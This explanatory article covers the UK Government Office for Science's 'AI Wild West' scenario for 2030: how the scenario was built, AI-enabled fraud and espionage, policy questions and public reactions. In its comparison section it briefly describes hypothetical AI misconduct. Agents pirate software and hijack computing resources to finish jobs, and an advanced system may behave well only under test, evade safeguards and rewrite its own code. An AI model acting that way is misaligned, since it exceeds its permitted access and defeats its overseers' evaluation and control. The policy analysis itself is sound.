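# The AI "Wild West" scenario in the UK Government Office for Science's frontier AI report

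## How the UK government built its five AI scenarios

The AI "Wild West" is one of five scenarios for artificial intelligence in 2030 that the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published in October 2023. In this scenario, many different people, companies and states run moderately capable AI systems, and the authorities struggle to cope with the resulting crime and espionage. GO-Science advises ministers and runs the government's Foresight projects, which study how a technology or a social problem might develop. It wrote the scenarios so that officials could test AI policies against them.

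### The summit and the documents

The UK hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the summit, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on managing the risks of AI together. To prepare for the summit, ministers released the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023) on 25 October. This discussion paper covered what the most advanced systems could do and what might go wrong with them.

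For the summit, the UK government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. In late 2023 this meant mainly the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The definition excludes powerful specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Because the definition changes as models improve, frontier AI in the scenarios means the most capable and general models of 2030. GO-Science also considered systems behind the frontier, since ordinary systems in 2030 could be far stronger than those of 2023. The "Wild West" scenario relies heavily on these less advanced systems.

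Short versions of the scenarios appeared in an annex to the UK government's discussion paper *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), which GO-Science researched between April and September of that year. The paper promised a fuller report "shortly", but the government did not publish it until 28 April 2025, eighteen months after the short versions. That report, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), is dated January 2024 and adds the method, longer narratives and the results of workshops with members of the public. Neither document is a statement of government policy.

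The five scenarios are:

- **Unpredictable Advanced AI:** open-source developers release highly capable but unpredictable models, and serious misuse and accidents follow.
- **AI Disrupts the Workforce:** technology firms deploy capable but narrow systems across business, and automation sets off a public backlash.
- **AI "Wild West":** a wide range of actors, including authoritarian states, run moderately capable systems, and misuse outgrows the authorities' means of dealing with it.
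- **Advanced AI on a Knife Edge:** highly general systems spread fast through the economy, and one may be too general for anyone to evaluate fully.
- **AI Disappoints:** progress is slower than many expected, and investors look elsewhere.

"Open source" in these texts usually means what people now call open-weight: anyone can download the trained model, run it and modify it.

### From 27 questions to 32 worlds

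GO-Science combined two methods. The first comes from its Futures Toolkit, a handbook for policymakers, and uses workshops where experts discuss what might change. The second is General Morphological Analysis, a technique for problems with many interacting factors that cannot be quantified. The analyst lists the possible states of each factor and then rules out inconsistent combinations.

The work had four stages. In the first, GO-Science looked for critical uncertainties, which are factors that are very important to the future of AI and very hard to predict. Through desk research and workshops, it identified 27 "sub-uncertainties", such as whether AI systems will improve themselves or how much conflict there will be in the world. (GO-Science does not explain why the table in its printed version has 29 entries.) It then grouped the sub-uncertainties into five critical uncertainties: capability;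 ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context.

The second stage turned each of the five into an axis with two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030.

| Critical uncertainty | One extreme | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Gradual improvement; systems answer requests under human oversight | An initial artificial general intelligence that acts without human input, sets its own goals and improves itself |
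| Ownership, access and constraints | Controlled access: mostly big technology firms, high investment and computing needs per model | Open access: more start-ups and open source, lower investment and computing needs per model |
| Safety | Safety measures keep pace; people can interpret the models | Safety measures lag; firms deploy systems before fully evaluating them |
| Level and distribution of use | AI is part of many daily practices, and the public is positive | AI is less embedded, and the public is negative |
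| Geopolitical context | Countries share resources and align their rules | Countries withhold resources and their rules diverge; more conflict |

Misuse is the main subject of the "Wild West" scenario, but GO-Science did not give it a separate axis. It listed misuse as a sub-uncertainty under level and distribution of use, an axis whose two extremes describe how far people adopt and welcome AI. Misuse enters the scenarios through the experts' reasoning about open access and weak safety, and through the narratives.

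Five axes with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. GO-Science calls the two-way split "unrealistically binary" but defends it as a way to reach a manageable number of scenarios.

### How 32 became five

In the third stage, GO-Science tested every outcome against every outcome on the other axes. Five axes make ten pairs of axes, each with four pairs of outcomes, so there are 40 judgements to make. Because a pair of outcomes fixes two axes and leaves three free, rejecting one removes 2³ = 8 of the 32 worlds. Thirteen worlds remained, so 19 had been removed. Two rejections could have removed at most 16, so if GO-Science worked by pairs alone, it must have rejected at least three. The methodology chapter does not list the rejected pairs.

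GO-Science published tables with examples of the outcomes that its experts thought fitted together best, which give a fair idea of how they judged the pairs. One example is low capability and open access, which the experts thought supported each other whichever one they started from. Starting from low capability, they reasoned that slow progress would mean no big breakthroughs and an end to "scaling laws", the trend by which models improve as developers add computing power and data. The leading laboratories would then lose the advantage that their money buys, and open-source developers would catch up. Starting from open access, the experts reasoned that a world of lower capability would probably have a more diverse market, with start-ups close behind the big firms.

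Part of this fit comes from the definitions. The axis defines open access as already including less investment and less computing power per model, so anyone who believes that capability grows with computing power has partly accepted before the workshop that open access goes with less capable models. GO-Science's glossary also says that axes of uncertainty should be independent of each other, and these clearly are not. If they were fully independent, the method could hardly work, because every combination would be coherent and none of the 32 worlds would be ruled out.

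In the same tables, the experts also linked low capability to weaker safety, reasoning that misuse could still grow in such a world, especially with a diverse array of systems that regulators find hard to cover. They linked open access to weaker safety because bad actors could get hold of the systems more easily and authorities would find it harder to monitor them. Together, these links account for most of the "Wild West" scenario. But the experts linked *high* capability to weaker safety as well, because safety work and regulation tend to lag behind fast progress. Since weaker safety fits with both low and high capability, pairing it with either does little to distinguish one scenario from another.

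The test also did not select the most likely scenarios. The experts thought high capability fit best with controlled access, since the largest models need the resources of the largest firms. The final five still included Unpredictable Advanced AI, in which anyone can get highly capable models. Its narrative makes this combination believable by having open-source developers join several narrower systems into powerful agents that need less computing power and data.

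Experts then voted on the 13 that remained, and GO-Science kept five that it judged "sufficiently diverse and interesting". In the fourth stage, it wrote the narratives and restored the detail that the two-way axes had left out. This is why the "Wild West" can have moderately capable AI, which neither end of the capability axis allows.

### Who took part

The documents give different numbers of contributors. GO-Science thanks over 50 experts for their help with the 2023 paper as a whole. The UK government says over 30 experts from industry and academia contributed to the scenarios in that paper, along with numerous government departments. The full scenarios report gives a figure of over 70, which includes policymakers and covers the work on both documents.

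GO-Science names 29 outside experts in the full report. Six worked at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and its co-founder Shane Legg. Most of the others came from British universities and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. The government side included the Home Office, the National Crime Agency, the National Cyber Security Centre and the intelligence agency GCHQ, all of which would have to respond to a "Wild West" scenario. Companies known for open models are barely represented. Stability AI, which makes open image generators, appears in the acknowledgements of the 2023 paper but not in those of the full report. This is a gap, because open access leads to so much of the harm in the scenarios, but it is hard to say whether a few more experts would have changed the vote.

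### Plausible, stretching and policy-off

Each scenario had to be plausible, stretching and "policy-off". To be plausible, it had to be something the experts generally felt could happen by 2030, with a coherent story of how the world got there. To be stretching, it had to be uncomfortable enough, and far enough from what officials already expected, to put a strategy under strain. "Policy-off" meant that the scenario included no new intervention by the UK government.

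The third rule can be criticised for predetermining the result, because only bleak scenarios remain once all future government action and every future that goes well are excluded. The scenarios also cannot show that new governance would fail, because none of them includes any. In the "Wild West" scenario, British authorities struggle with roughly the laws and powers they had in 2023.

GO-Science left new policies out of the scenarios because it reasoned that a policy can only be tested against a world that does not already contain it. If a scenario already included the policy and a guess at how well it worked, the test would only reproduce that guess. The scenarios were mainly meant for stress-testing. A team takes a proposed policy and asks, for each scenario, what would make it easier or harder to deliver, whether people in 2030 would call it a success, who would gain or lose from it, and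 what the government would have to change now to make it work. For example, a policy might require the original developers of a model to test it for dangerous abilities before release. This would cover nearly all the important developers if a few large firms were in control, but in the "Wild West" it would miss developers abroad and everyone who modifies an open model afterwards. GO-Science drew a similar lesson, that effective rules may have to cover any developer or user where highly capable open-source systems emerge.

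This is a good defence of the policy-off rule, but the rule does not fully explain why the scenarios are so gloomy. GO-Science also decided to leave out any scenario that was "largely benign or favourable". It justified this by saying that most of its experts thought good outcomes would need policy, and it put the possible benefits of AI in a separate sketch of a positive future. Scenarios can follow the policy-off rule without excluding favourable futures, as GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the successor to the 2023 set, shows. It keeps the rule, adds a principle that the scenarios should explore both risks and opportunities, and includes a future with an economic boom. International standards help to keep AI secure in that future, which the rule permits because it excludes only what the UK government might do.

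GO-Science calls it "implausible" that the UK government would do nothing before 2030 to steer towards something better, so it does not present a policy-off world as a realistic forecast.

### Haste, age and the missing odds

The authors developed the scenarios and had experts review them "swiftly" to be ready for the summit, and they accept that they may have missed evidence or perspectives as a result. In the 2023 paper they thank their experts for help given "often with unreasonable deadlines". They also note that many of their references were preprints, that the behavioural and social sciences deserved more attention, and that the scenarios may not suit every policy question.

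The Government Office for Science also warned that parts of the scenarios might soon become dated, and the late publication made this worse. The full report, with the longer "Wild West" narrative, came out in April 2025, but its survey of the field went up only to about October 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model. The narrative likewise reflected a view of the future from before the summit.

GO-Science did not assign probabilities to the five scenarios. Each scenario had to be plausible, and the experts voted on which worlds would make a varied and useful set. The inclusion of the "Wild West" is therefore no evidence that the government thought it likely, or more likely than the eight shortlisted worlds that were not selected. The 2026 update places estimates of likelihood outside its scope. In both 2023 and 2026, GO-Science expected the real future to mix elements of all its scenarios.

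## What the AI "Wild West" scenario describes

In the "Wild West" scenario, AI improves at a moderate pace through the 2020s, without a breakthrough to human-level general intelligence. Even so, by 2030 the British authorities are struggling with the crime and spying that AI makes possible. GO-Science rates every scenario from 1 to 5 on each of the five critical uncertainties, and gives this one 3 for capability, 5 for open access, 2 for safety, 3 for use and 2 for global cooperation.

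### From convincing fakes to overwhelmed authorities

In the scenario, ordinary generative AI lets anyone make long, high-quality videos by 2030, and people can hardly tell AI output from human work. Cloning a voice or other biometric data is accurate and easy. Free language models write large volumes of sophisticated text that nobody can identify as machine-made. Fraudsters therefore need no talent for writing or imitation, and victims can no longer spot them by clumsy wording or an odd voice.

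The "Wild West" depends on there being many suppliers of AI tools, as well as good fakes. If a few firms controlled the tools, they could refuse suspicious requests and close accounts. In GO-Science's narrative, the big laboratories compete with start-ups and open-source developers in many countries. The laboratories keep buying the most successful start-ups, but new products appear so quickly that the market stays diverse. A new generation of more open and interconnected internet platforms helps start-ups spread their tools and makes it easier for misuse to go unchecked.

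In the scenario, authoritarian states also supply AI models. They use AI widely at home to deliver services and carry out surveillance, and the data they collect leads to breakthroughs in capability. They then release some of the most advanced models of 2030. People in the UK start using these models because they are more accurate at certain tasks, although use in some critical sectors stays low. The UK cannot easily oversee these suppliers, which may have their own reasons for collecting information about users.

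Monitoring so many scattered systems is hard. Open models make this harder, because the original developer cannot control what others do with a model after releasing it. In its 2023 paper, the UK government warned that open models "dramatically" increase the number of people any regulation would have to cover.

Several kinds of misuse then increase. Criminal groups scam many members of the public and steal their identities. States and other groups clone voices and faces for espionage, misinformation and political interference. Foreign nations steal trade secrets from businesses on a large scale. AI also helps radicalise people and turn them away from democratic politics. Fraud losses hold back the economy, and schools have to teach children who are confused about what a fact is because of AI-generated content.

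The authorities cannot handle the volume and variety of all this. Governments focus on the immediate crisis, which leaves little attention for long-term rules, and they struggle to hold offenders to account across borders. Even if the democracies agree on a way forward, other blocs approach AI with different priorities and values. This lack of agreement presumably worsens the crisis by leaving offenders safe places to work from, though GO-Science does not say this explicitly.

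The scenario's weakest assumption is that defenders fall behind. According to the report's evidence chapter, defenders already use AI to detect known types of fraud, and the National Cyber Security Centre expects it to get better at spotting cyber-attacks, finding weaknesses in systems and writing secure code. Banks and software companies have strong commercial reasons to buy such tools without any new policy, so the policy-off rule does not explain why these defences fail to contain the problem. The chapter leaves open whether the security community will find the skills and money it needs, and the "Wild West" narrative in effect assumes that it will not. That is more plausible for a small business or a local council than for a large bank.

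### Three turning points in 2025

For each scenario, GO-Science's full report lists events in 2025 that would lead to it. The "Wild West" has three:

- **Criminal add-ons.** Capable, easy-to-use plug-ins for open-source language models start appearing on the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through anonymising software. Their makers have tailored them for phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or money) and identity theft.
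- **New platforms with weak moderation.** Companies launch a new generation of platforms for socialising and shopping. They take time to work out how to moderate them, so misinformation and scams spread even more easily than on the platforms of the early 2020s.
- **AI products from authoritarian states.** These states begin to market AI services worldwide, at competitive prices and with advanced capability. Some people and businesses in the UK find them useful for everyday tasks, while many others are more cautious.

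The first event gives criminals better tools, the second gives them somewhere to use those tools, and the third adds suppliers beyond the reach of British law. Only the third involves advances in the models. The plug-ins work with open models already in circulation, and the platforms cause problems because of how their owners run them.

The second event does not explain well why the crisis lasts until 2030, because the problem should ease after a few years if the platforms only need time to develop moderation. GO-Science gives a more lasting reason elsewhere in the narrative, where it says the openness of the new platforms makes misuse harder to check.

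### How the story changed between versions

The short version of October 2023 omits the turning points but otherwise follows the same outline. The most important difference concerns espionage through commercial AI. The 2023 paper mentions only "concerns" that AI products from authoritarian states might enable spying or interference, while in GO-Science's full report people have begun to use these products for both. The full report is not quite consistent, however, because in another passage countries still dispute whether the tools are used to spy for the states that made them. One reading is that the spying has started but nobody has proved it to everyone's satisfaction.

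The full version also attributes the theft of trade secrets to other nations, whereas the 2023 paper did not say who was responsible. Other changes make the scenario milder. In the 2023 paper, rising misuse caused "societal unrest", and people saw the internet as increasingly polluted and worried about the historical record. The full version drops all of this and says that some people use AI intensively while others are wary of it.

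### Who uses AI, and who gains

The full report includes estimates of how far different groups have adopted AI by 2030. GO-Science derived them from the narrative rather than from a quantitative study, so they show how it imagined the scenario and are not separate evidence for it.

| Group or area | Adoption in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Higher-skilled people | High |
| Lower-skilled people | Medium low |
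| Start-ups | High |
| Large businesses | Medium |
| Other small and medium-sized businesses | Medium |
| Public sector | Medium low |
| Automation of cognitive tasks | High |
| Automation of physical tasks | Medium low |
| UK | Medium |
| Rest of the world | Medium high |

Most of this adoption involves less capable systems that help with everyday tasks. GO-Science says the systems are fairly easy to use, which helps people of all skill levels take them up, but the gap between higher-skilled and lower-skilled people is still wide. The UK trails the rest of the world, partly because authoritarian states with stricter controls generally use AI more widely.

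The public sector's low rating matters because public services are among the likely targets of attack. The table does not include criminals, but the scenario's events could only happen if they adopted new tools at least as quickly as start-ups do. Public services would then have to defend themselves against attackers who adopt new tools much faster than they do.

The public sector and large businesses also do not adopt AI from authoritarian states, which makes it less clear how foreign states steal so many trade secrets. They might reach large companies through smaller suppliers or through employees who use the products privately. They might also use cloned voices and ordinary hacking, which do not require the victim to use a foreign product. GO-Science does not say which route matters most, but a ban on foreign AI products would help only with the routes through suppliers and employees.

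The scenario also has benefits. New digital industries grow up around AI, and people can choose from a wide range of systems. Businesses become more productive, at first by automating administrative work. AI assistants give people, mainly the young, better access to digital skills, and start-ups use AI to monitor the environment and manage energy use. Automation removes jobs in areas such as computer programming, though the new industries make up for some of the losses. As AI keeps improving, more people fear an unemployment crisis.

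### Many ordinary crimes

In the "Wild West" scenario, people direct the harm. No AI system escapes its operators or pursues goals of its own, and the damage does not depend on any one system being especially powerful. The systems are "moderately capable" relative to the self-improving AI at the top of the capability scale, but the convincing fakes in this scenario still go well beyond what was easy to make in 2023.

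The number of cases alone can overwhelm an authority. Suppose a fraud unit can investigate 1,000 cases a month. If AI raises the number of reports from 2,000 to 10,000 a month, the share the unit investigates falls from half to a tenth, even if no single fraud is worse than before. Offenders are then less likely to be caught, which may encourage more people to commit fraud.

The variety of AI tools also makes misuse harder to counter. A bank can train its staff to recognise one kind of scam, but that training soon goes out of date if criminals can switch between cloned voices, fake videos and phishing emails, each made with a different tool. Shutting down one supplier achieves little when many others offer similar tools.

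### Why safety scores only 2 out of 5

According to GO-Science, mainstream AI companies in this scenario have built "relatively effective" safety systems, but the scenario scores only 2 for safety on a scale of 1 to 5.

The formal definitions only partly explain this. GO-Science lists five topics under safety: whether people can control a system, whether they can understand how it works, how it behaves in new settings, whether it reflects society's values without bias, and how much control it has over critical systems. It puts misuse under "level and distribution of use". Read literally, these definitions mean that a crime wave should not lower the safety score if the models used raise no concerns on those five topics.

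The description of the "less safe" end of the scale fits the scenario somewhat better. It includes models that reflect a limited set of values, which could apply to models from authoritarian states. It also includes harmful output and the use of AI in new settings before anyone has fully evaluated it, which could apply to modified open models. But it also mentions models becoming harder to understand and critical systems depending on unreliable AI, and nothing in the narrative suggests either. The score might also be an average for the whole market, which careless suppliers could pull down while the big companies did well, but GO-Science does not describe it as one.

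More likely, GO-Science and its experts counted misuse as a safety problem despite listing it elsewhere. The experts had linked open access to weaker safety because open access makes misuse easier. The evidence chapter's discussion of safety covers safeguards that make models refuse harmful requests. At the public workshops, facilitators defined safety as how likely a system is "to make mistakes or be mis-used". GO-Science also states in the safety section of the "Wild West" narrative that the main safety challenges "relate to controlling misuse".

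In its 2026 update, GO-Science renamed this uncertainty "security" and included malicious use in it. The lowest score now describes a world where malfunctions and malicious use are severe and widespread, so a 2 for the "Wild West" would be easy to understand. The office changed the name for clarity after peer review and did not mention the earlier mismatch.

If officials testing a policy against the scenario took the score to mean that the leading models were badly built, they might focus on those models, which are the safer part of the market, and miss most of the tools criminals use.

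### The policy questions and the cost to competition

The 2023 paper ends the scenario with three policy questions: how to regulate such diverse systems, whether the authorities need AI-based enforcement to cope with the volume of misuse, and how to support organisations that attacks and fraud are starting to overwhelm. The full report adds questions about models designed to avoid detection and about reaching global agreement when AI systems carry different values.

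GO-Science advises policymakers to consider how their rules would work if AI development slowed and smaller or non-American developers caught up. The UK could set standards for products sold there, but it would have trouble enforcing them against a foreign developer who gives a model away.

The case for AI-based enforcement is that human investigators cannot keep up with automated crime. GO-Science suggests that police and security services may need AI to handle high volumes of misuse, and that online moderation systems and laws may also have to change. If nobody can identify AI-generated text, as in the scenario, enforcement would have to rely on other signs, such as unusual payments or groups of linked accounts. The same difficulty affects GO-Science's proposal for systems that help the public recognise AI-generated content. Criminals will not label their fakes, so it may work better to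 attach proof of origin to genuine recordings and messages.

GO-Science recommends giving public services the tools and technical expertise to withstand attacks, teaching the public about AI, and building international cooperation. These measures would help in all five scenarios and do not require the government to decide who may develop AI.

Restricting who may develop AI would be a harder choice, because fewer suppliers would be easier to monitor, but the variety of suppliers also produces the scenario's new products, innovation and choice. GO-Science therefore warns that any regulation that makes it harder for new developers to compete with established firms must take this loss into account. In the 2023 paper, the government also noted that in a concentrated market, a fault or bias in one of a few dominant models could spread through everything built on it, and that the models' owners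 might gain too much influence over their own regulation.

A costly licensing scheme could deprive Britain of much of the benefit of a diverse market without preventing most of the crime. Large companies could afford to comply, but honest British start-ups might give up, and criminals and many foreign developers would stay outside the scheme. Rules aimed at fraud, impersonation and the theft of secrets would do less damage to competition, but the authorities would still have too many offenders to pursue.

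## How it compares with the other four scenarios, and how people reacted

The "Wild West" is one of two scenarios in which anyone can obtain the leading AI systems. In the other three, large technology firms control them, so the government at least knows whom to regulate. GO-Science's scores for the five scenarios, which run from 1 (low) to 5 (high), show this split. A high access score means open access.

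| Critical uncertainty | AI "Wild West" | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

### Who controls the systems and what goes wrong

In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers release the most powerful systems. A shortage of advanced chips in 2025 pushes them towards designs that need less computing power, and in the late 2020s they produce agents that can plan and carry out long tasks alone. Some of the harm is accidental, because the agents pirate software and hijack computing resources to finish a job. People also use the agents for cyber-attacks on public services, and by 2030 terrorist groups are using them to develop bioweapons.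 The big laboratories catch up within weeks, but attackers have already done a lot of damage and still have the tools.

In the "AI Disrupts the Workforce" scenario, technology giants control AI systems that are narrow and mostly work as their operators expect. The harm comes from businesses using these systems for their intended purpose. Firms in areas such as accounting, IT and transport need fewer staff, unemployment and poverty rise, and the public turns against AI. GO-Science concludes that AI could do serious economic and social harm even if technical safety measures succeed and criminals make little use of it.

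In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, one large company launches a system it calls artificial general intelligence. It sells access but keeps the model secret. Most people are better off, and some employers introduce shorter working weeks. The worst harm has not happened yet, but evaluators cannot tell whether the system is safe or only behaves well when it recognises a test. Some researchers fear that it could get around its safeguards and improve its own code. Hackers are also trying to steal it.

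In the "AI Disappoints" scenario, big laboratories still lead, but slow progress gives open-source developers a chance to catch up. Much of the harm comes from organisations that rely on inaccurate systems to make decisions about people. Criminals still use AI against vulnerable groups, but GO-Science describes the scale and severity of misuse as relatively low. In 2025, delays to several high-profile systems lead investors to pull out so fast that they cause a brief financial crisis. Money later moves into fusion energy and quantum computing.

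Some misuse occurs in nearly every scenario, but only in the "Wild West" is it the main problem from beginning to end.

### The closest scenario

Unpredictable Advanced AI is the closest scenario to the "Wild West" by a simple measure, the sum of the differences between their scores. It differs by 2 points on capability, 0 on access and 1 each on safety, use and global cooperation, for a total of 5. The total is 9 for AI Disrupts the Workforce and 10 each for Knife Edge and AI Disappoints.

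These sums are only illustrative. The scores are rough rankings, so a step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as a step from 4 to 5, and adding them up treats all five uncertainties as equally important. The result also depends heavily on access, which accounts for 4 points of the difference in each of the three controlled-access scenarios. Without access, the totals would be 5, 5, 6 and 6, and AI Disrupts the Workforce would be as close to the Wild West scenario as Unpredictable Advanced AI.

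The two open-access scenarios also differ in how much warning the authorities get. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, the mid-2020s are fairly calm and the authorities contain most misuse, until a sudden advance in autonomous agents overwhelms them within weeks. In the "Wild West", ordinary misuse grows throughout the decade, so the authorities have years of warning but still cannot keep up with the number of cases.

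The two scenarios would therefore need different preparations. For Unpredictable Advanced AI, GO-Science suggests that policymakers consider ways to track, control or shut down open models after release. A government would have to be ready to do this very quickly, because one successful attack could be catastrophic. In the "Wild West", shutting down one model would achieve much less, and the authorities would mainly need the capacity to handle many smaller crimes.

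### No scenario has open and safe AI

The two open-access scenarios score 1 and 2 on safety, while the three controlled-access scenarios score 4 or 5. On access, every scenario scores either 1 or 5. Officials therefore cannot use the set to test a policy in a world where AI is both open and reasonably safe, or in a mixed market like that of 2023, when Meta released capable open models and its main rivals kept theirs closed.

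There are good reasons to link open access with low safety. A company that runs a model on its own computers can fix a fault for every user at once, but it cannot once people have their own copies and can remove the safeguards. GO-Science's experts also thought that countries would struggle to cooperate on AI if nobody controlled access to it.

Openness can also make AI safer, which counts against the link. The UK government noted that a larger community of developers can examine open systems and find biases, risks and faults. It also said that weaknesses could spread from a few dominant closed models, and gave the example of prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a model reads. Open access also keeps a few companies from holding all the power, and that concentration of power is one of GO-Science's main worries about the Knife Edge scenario.

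These arguments partly concern different harms. Outside scrutiny is good at finding accidental faults, but it does little to stop a fraudster from using a working model to write scam messages. The link between openness and low safety is therefore more convincing for the "Wild West", where misuse is the main problem, than for open AI in general. But the amount of fraud also depends on banks, online platforms and the police, and a world with open models and strong defences against crime seems coherent.

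The link between controlled access and *high* safety has less support. In GO-Science's tables of which outcomes fit together best, the experts matched controlled access with higher capability, higher use and more global cooperation, but not with greater safety. They also thought that high capability went with weaker safety, yet Knife Edge scores 5 for capability and 4 for safety. In the narratives, GO-Science gives reasons for the high safety scores, such as laboratories developing safeguards alongside more capable models, but it chose to include these developments, and they do not follow from controlled access.

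The scoring probably exaggerates the pattern too. AI Disrupts the Workforce scores the maximum of 5 for safety, although firms in that scenario use AI to make decisions without effective checks for bias, and GO-Science lists bias as a safety topic. The "Wild West" scores only 2, largely because of misuse, which GO-Science lists under a different heading. The two scores would be closer if GO-Science had applied its definitions strictly.

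This gap could mislead officials considering a ban on powerful open models. They would find two scenarios in which a ban might prevent serious harm and three in which there was little at the frontier to ban. A ban would reduce innovation in the "Wild West", but it would not destroy a safely working open market in any of the five scenarios. GO-Science does not recommend a ban and treats the right degree of openness as a contested question. A team working on this question could usefully add a sixth scenario, with open models and good safety.

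### Testing one policy in two scenarios

GO-Science's stress-test is a blank grid with four questions for each scenario. Suppose the government proposes to prevent serious harm from AI by licensing only the developers of the largest models. To keep their licences, developers must test their models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft. The answers below are illustrative and do not come from GO-Science.

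| Question | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife Edge |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the policy easier or harder to deliver? | The big laboratories can comply easily. Many harmful tools come from smaller developers, modified open models and foreign states. | Very few companies can build such a system, so regulators can find them. Nobody fully trusts the tests, and the company may be based abroad. |
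| Do people in 2030 call it a success? | Mostly not. Licensed firms behave well, but fraud keeps rising. | Perhaps. Regulators can see what the company is doing, but a licence may give false confidence. |
| Who gains and who loses? | Customers of licensed firms gain a little. Victims of fraud gain almost nothing, and small developers escape the cost. | The public gains if the licence prevents a disaster. Established firms may also gain, because new rivals need a licence. |
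| What should the government change now? | Add measures against fraud and impersonation that apply whatever model the offender uses. | Require ways to withdraw or contain a model, and continue testing after release. |

Licensing does much better in Knife Edge because the danger there comes from the companies that need a licence. It may still be worthwhile despite its poor result in the "Wild West", because it could prevent a disaster involving a very large model. But that result means ministers should not present it as an answer to AI-enabled fraud.

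GO-Science also recommends testing plans against unlikely shocks, such as a security breach that makes a leading firm's models available to everyone. In Knife Edge, this would quickly undo much of the benefit of licensing, because people with stolen copies would be unlicensed and the authorities would face many of the problems of the two open-access scenarios. The licence's security conditions might therefore matter more than its tests.

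The grid cannot show how much to spend on each scenario, because GO-Science gave no probabilities. The answers also depend on the judgement of whoever fills it in. For instance, a team that expected banks to block most AI-enabled fraud would worry less about the "Wild West" column.

### What members of the public thought

GO-Science commissioned the research company Thinks to study public views of the scenarios. Thinks recruited 32 people in three locations, with a mix of backgrounds and opinions on AI, who each attended two workshops. Participants discussed the opportunities, risks and plausibility of each scenario at the first workshop, which was held face to face. They then reviewed the findings online at the second and discussed who should act on them.

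Participants' main worries about the "Wild West" were sophisticated fraud and large-scale misuse. They thought the police would struggle to deal with these and that everyone would be vulnerable. They also feared that people would become too dependent on AI, lose skills and have less contact with one another. One participant expected access to depend on "what you can afford". This differs from the worry in GO-Science's narrative, where criminals benefit from free models.

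They also saw benefits, such as AI that orders the shopping and watches that detect a heart attack and call for help, but thought the risks were greater overall. The scenario left them feeling powerless over how companies and governments develop and regulate AI. They found it somewhat plausible if the government failed to regulate AI well.

Participants did not find the "Wild West" the most believable scenario. They considered Unpredictable Advanced AI largely plausible, and some felt it was already starting to happen. They saw AI Disrupts the Workforce as inevitable, but were divided on Knife Edge and AI Disappoints. They preferred AI Disappoints to the others because it avoided the main dangers. One participant said, "society is still here, and jobs are still here". Some accepted that this might mean wasting money on AI that never worked very well.

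These findings are weak evidence of how common such views are in Britain, because the sample was small and GO-Science does not report how many participants held each opinion. It acknowledges that it ran the exercise faster and on a smaller scale than it would have liked, and its experts wanted a much larger public dialogue.

The way Thinks presented the scenarios also shaped the answers. Facilitators told participants that the scenarios focused on risks and left out new regulation, then asked them to react to summaries and prompts. It is unsurprising, then, that people saw more risks than benefits and wanted the government to act, although they had expressed more concern than excitement before seeing the scenarios. Some of the benefits they mentioned, such as automated shopping, came from the prompts.

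Some participants thought AI Disappoints was ideal because it combined high safety with high "constraints". Thinks had defined constraints as including stricter regulation as well as limited access to data and computing power. None of the scenarios contains new UK regulation, so these participants may have liked AI Disappoints partly for rules it does not have.

Policymakers should read the full account of the workshops as well as GO-Science's summary table. The table lists dependence on AI, poorer mental health and lost skills among the risks of the "Wild West" and puts "AI misuse" last. It leaves out fraud and policing, although these were participants' greatest concerns about the scenario.

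### How the press, lawyers and teachers responded

Outside government, press reports, legal briefings and teaching material contain little discussion of the "Wild West" scenario. In October 2023, journalists tended to lead with human extinction or jobs. The Journal took its headline, *Insufficient evidence to rule out threat to humanity from AI* (2023), from a sentence on existential risk in the government's paper. BreakingNews.ie's *What are the benefits and risks of frontier AI?* covered the same sentence and the possible loss of jobs. It also quoted the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, as saying that extinction was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over".

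In *AI may be coming for your job*, Big Issue interviewed James Hayton, a professor at Warwick Business School, about automation. He argued that employers can choose whether to replace workers or help them do more, and gave the example of a company that moved staff into better roles after AI cut three days of scheduling work to three hours. His argument is a useful reply to the AI Disrupts the Workforce scenario, where job losses can seem unavoidable, but it has little bearing on organised crime.

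City A.M.'s *No10*, a report in a London business newspaper, covered much more of the "Wild West" but did not name it. It quoted the scenario's passages on undetectable fakes, organised crime, stolen trade secrets and a polluted internet, and mentioned a recent fake recording of Keir Starmer, then leader of the Labour Party. But it presented them as general risks of AI, and it wrongly attached the "Wild West" phrase "unemployment crisis" to the workforce scenario. It also left out the explanation that connects the harms, which is that too many different people supply and use the tools for the authorities to keep up.

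The "Wild West" scenario probably attracted less attention because fraud and fake recordings were already familiar in 2023. Extinction made a more dramatic headline, and nearly every reader could relate to a story about jobs.

Lawyers mostly summarised the documents for their clients. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023) introduced the papers for the summit and noted the government's broad definition of safety risks, which ranged from artificial general intelligence to deepfakes that reduce trust in online information. After the full report appeared in 2025, Zac Bourne and Hidayah Ismail summarised it for the law firm Burges Salmon in *Policymaking for Frontier AI in 2030*. They noted that the scenarios might date quickly but considered them useful for identifying risks and planning strategy. Their short entry on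 the "Wild West" repeated GO-Science's points about the range of suppliers and the rise of malicious tools, but omitted its point that the number of different systems causes problems for the authorities.

Digital Policy Alert's *Government Office for Science published AI 2030 Scenarios report* (2025), an entry in a database of technology regulation, focused on the power of a few large technology firms. That concern fits the controlled-access scenarios, whereas in the "Wild West" scenario the trouble comes from having too many suppliers.

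BlueDot Impact included the UK government's 2023 paper in the podcast for its AI Safety Fundamentals courses. Its introduction presents all five scenarios together and does not single out the "Wild West".

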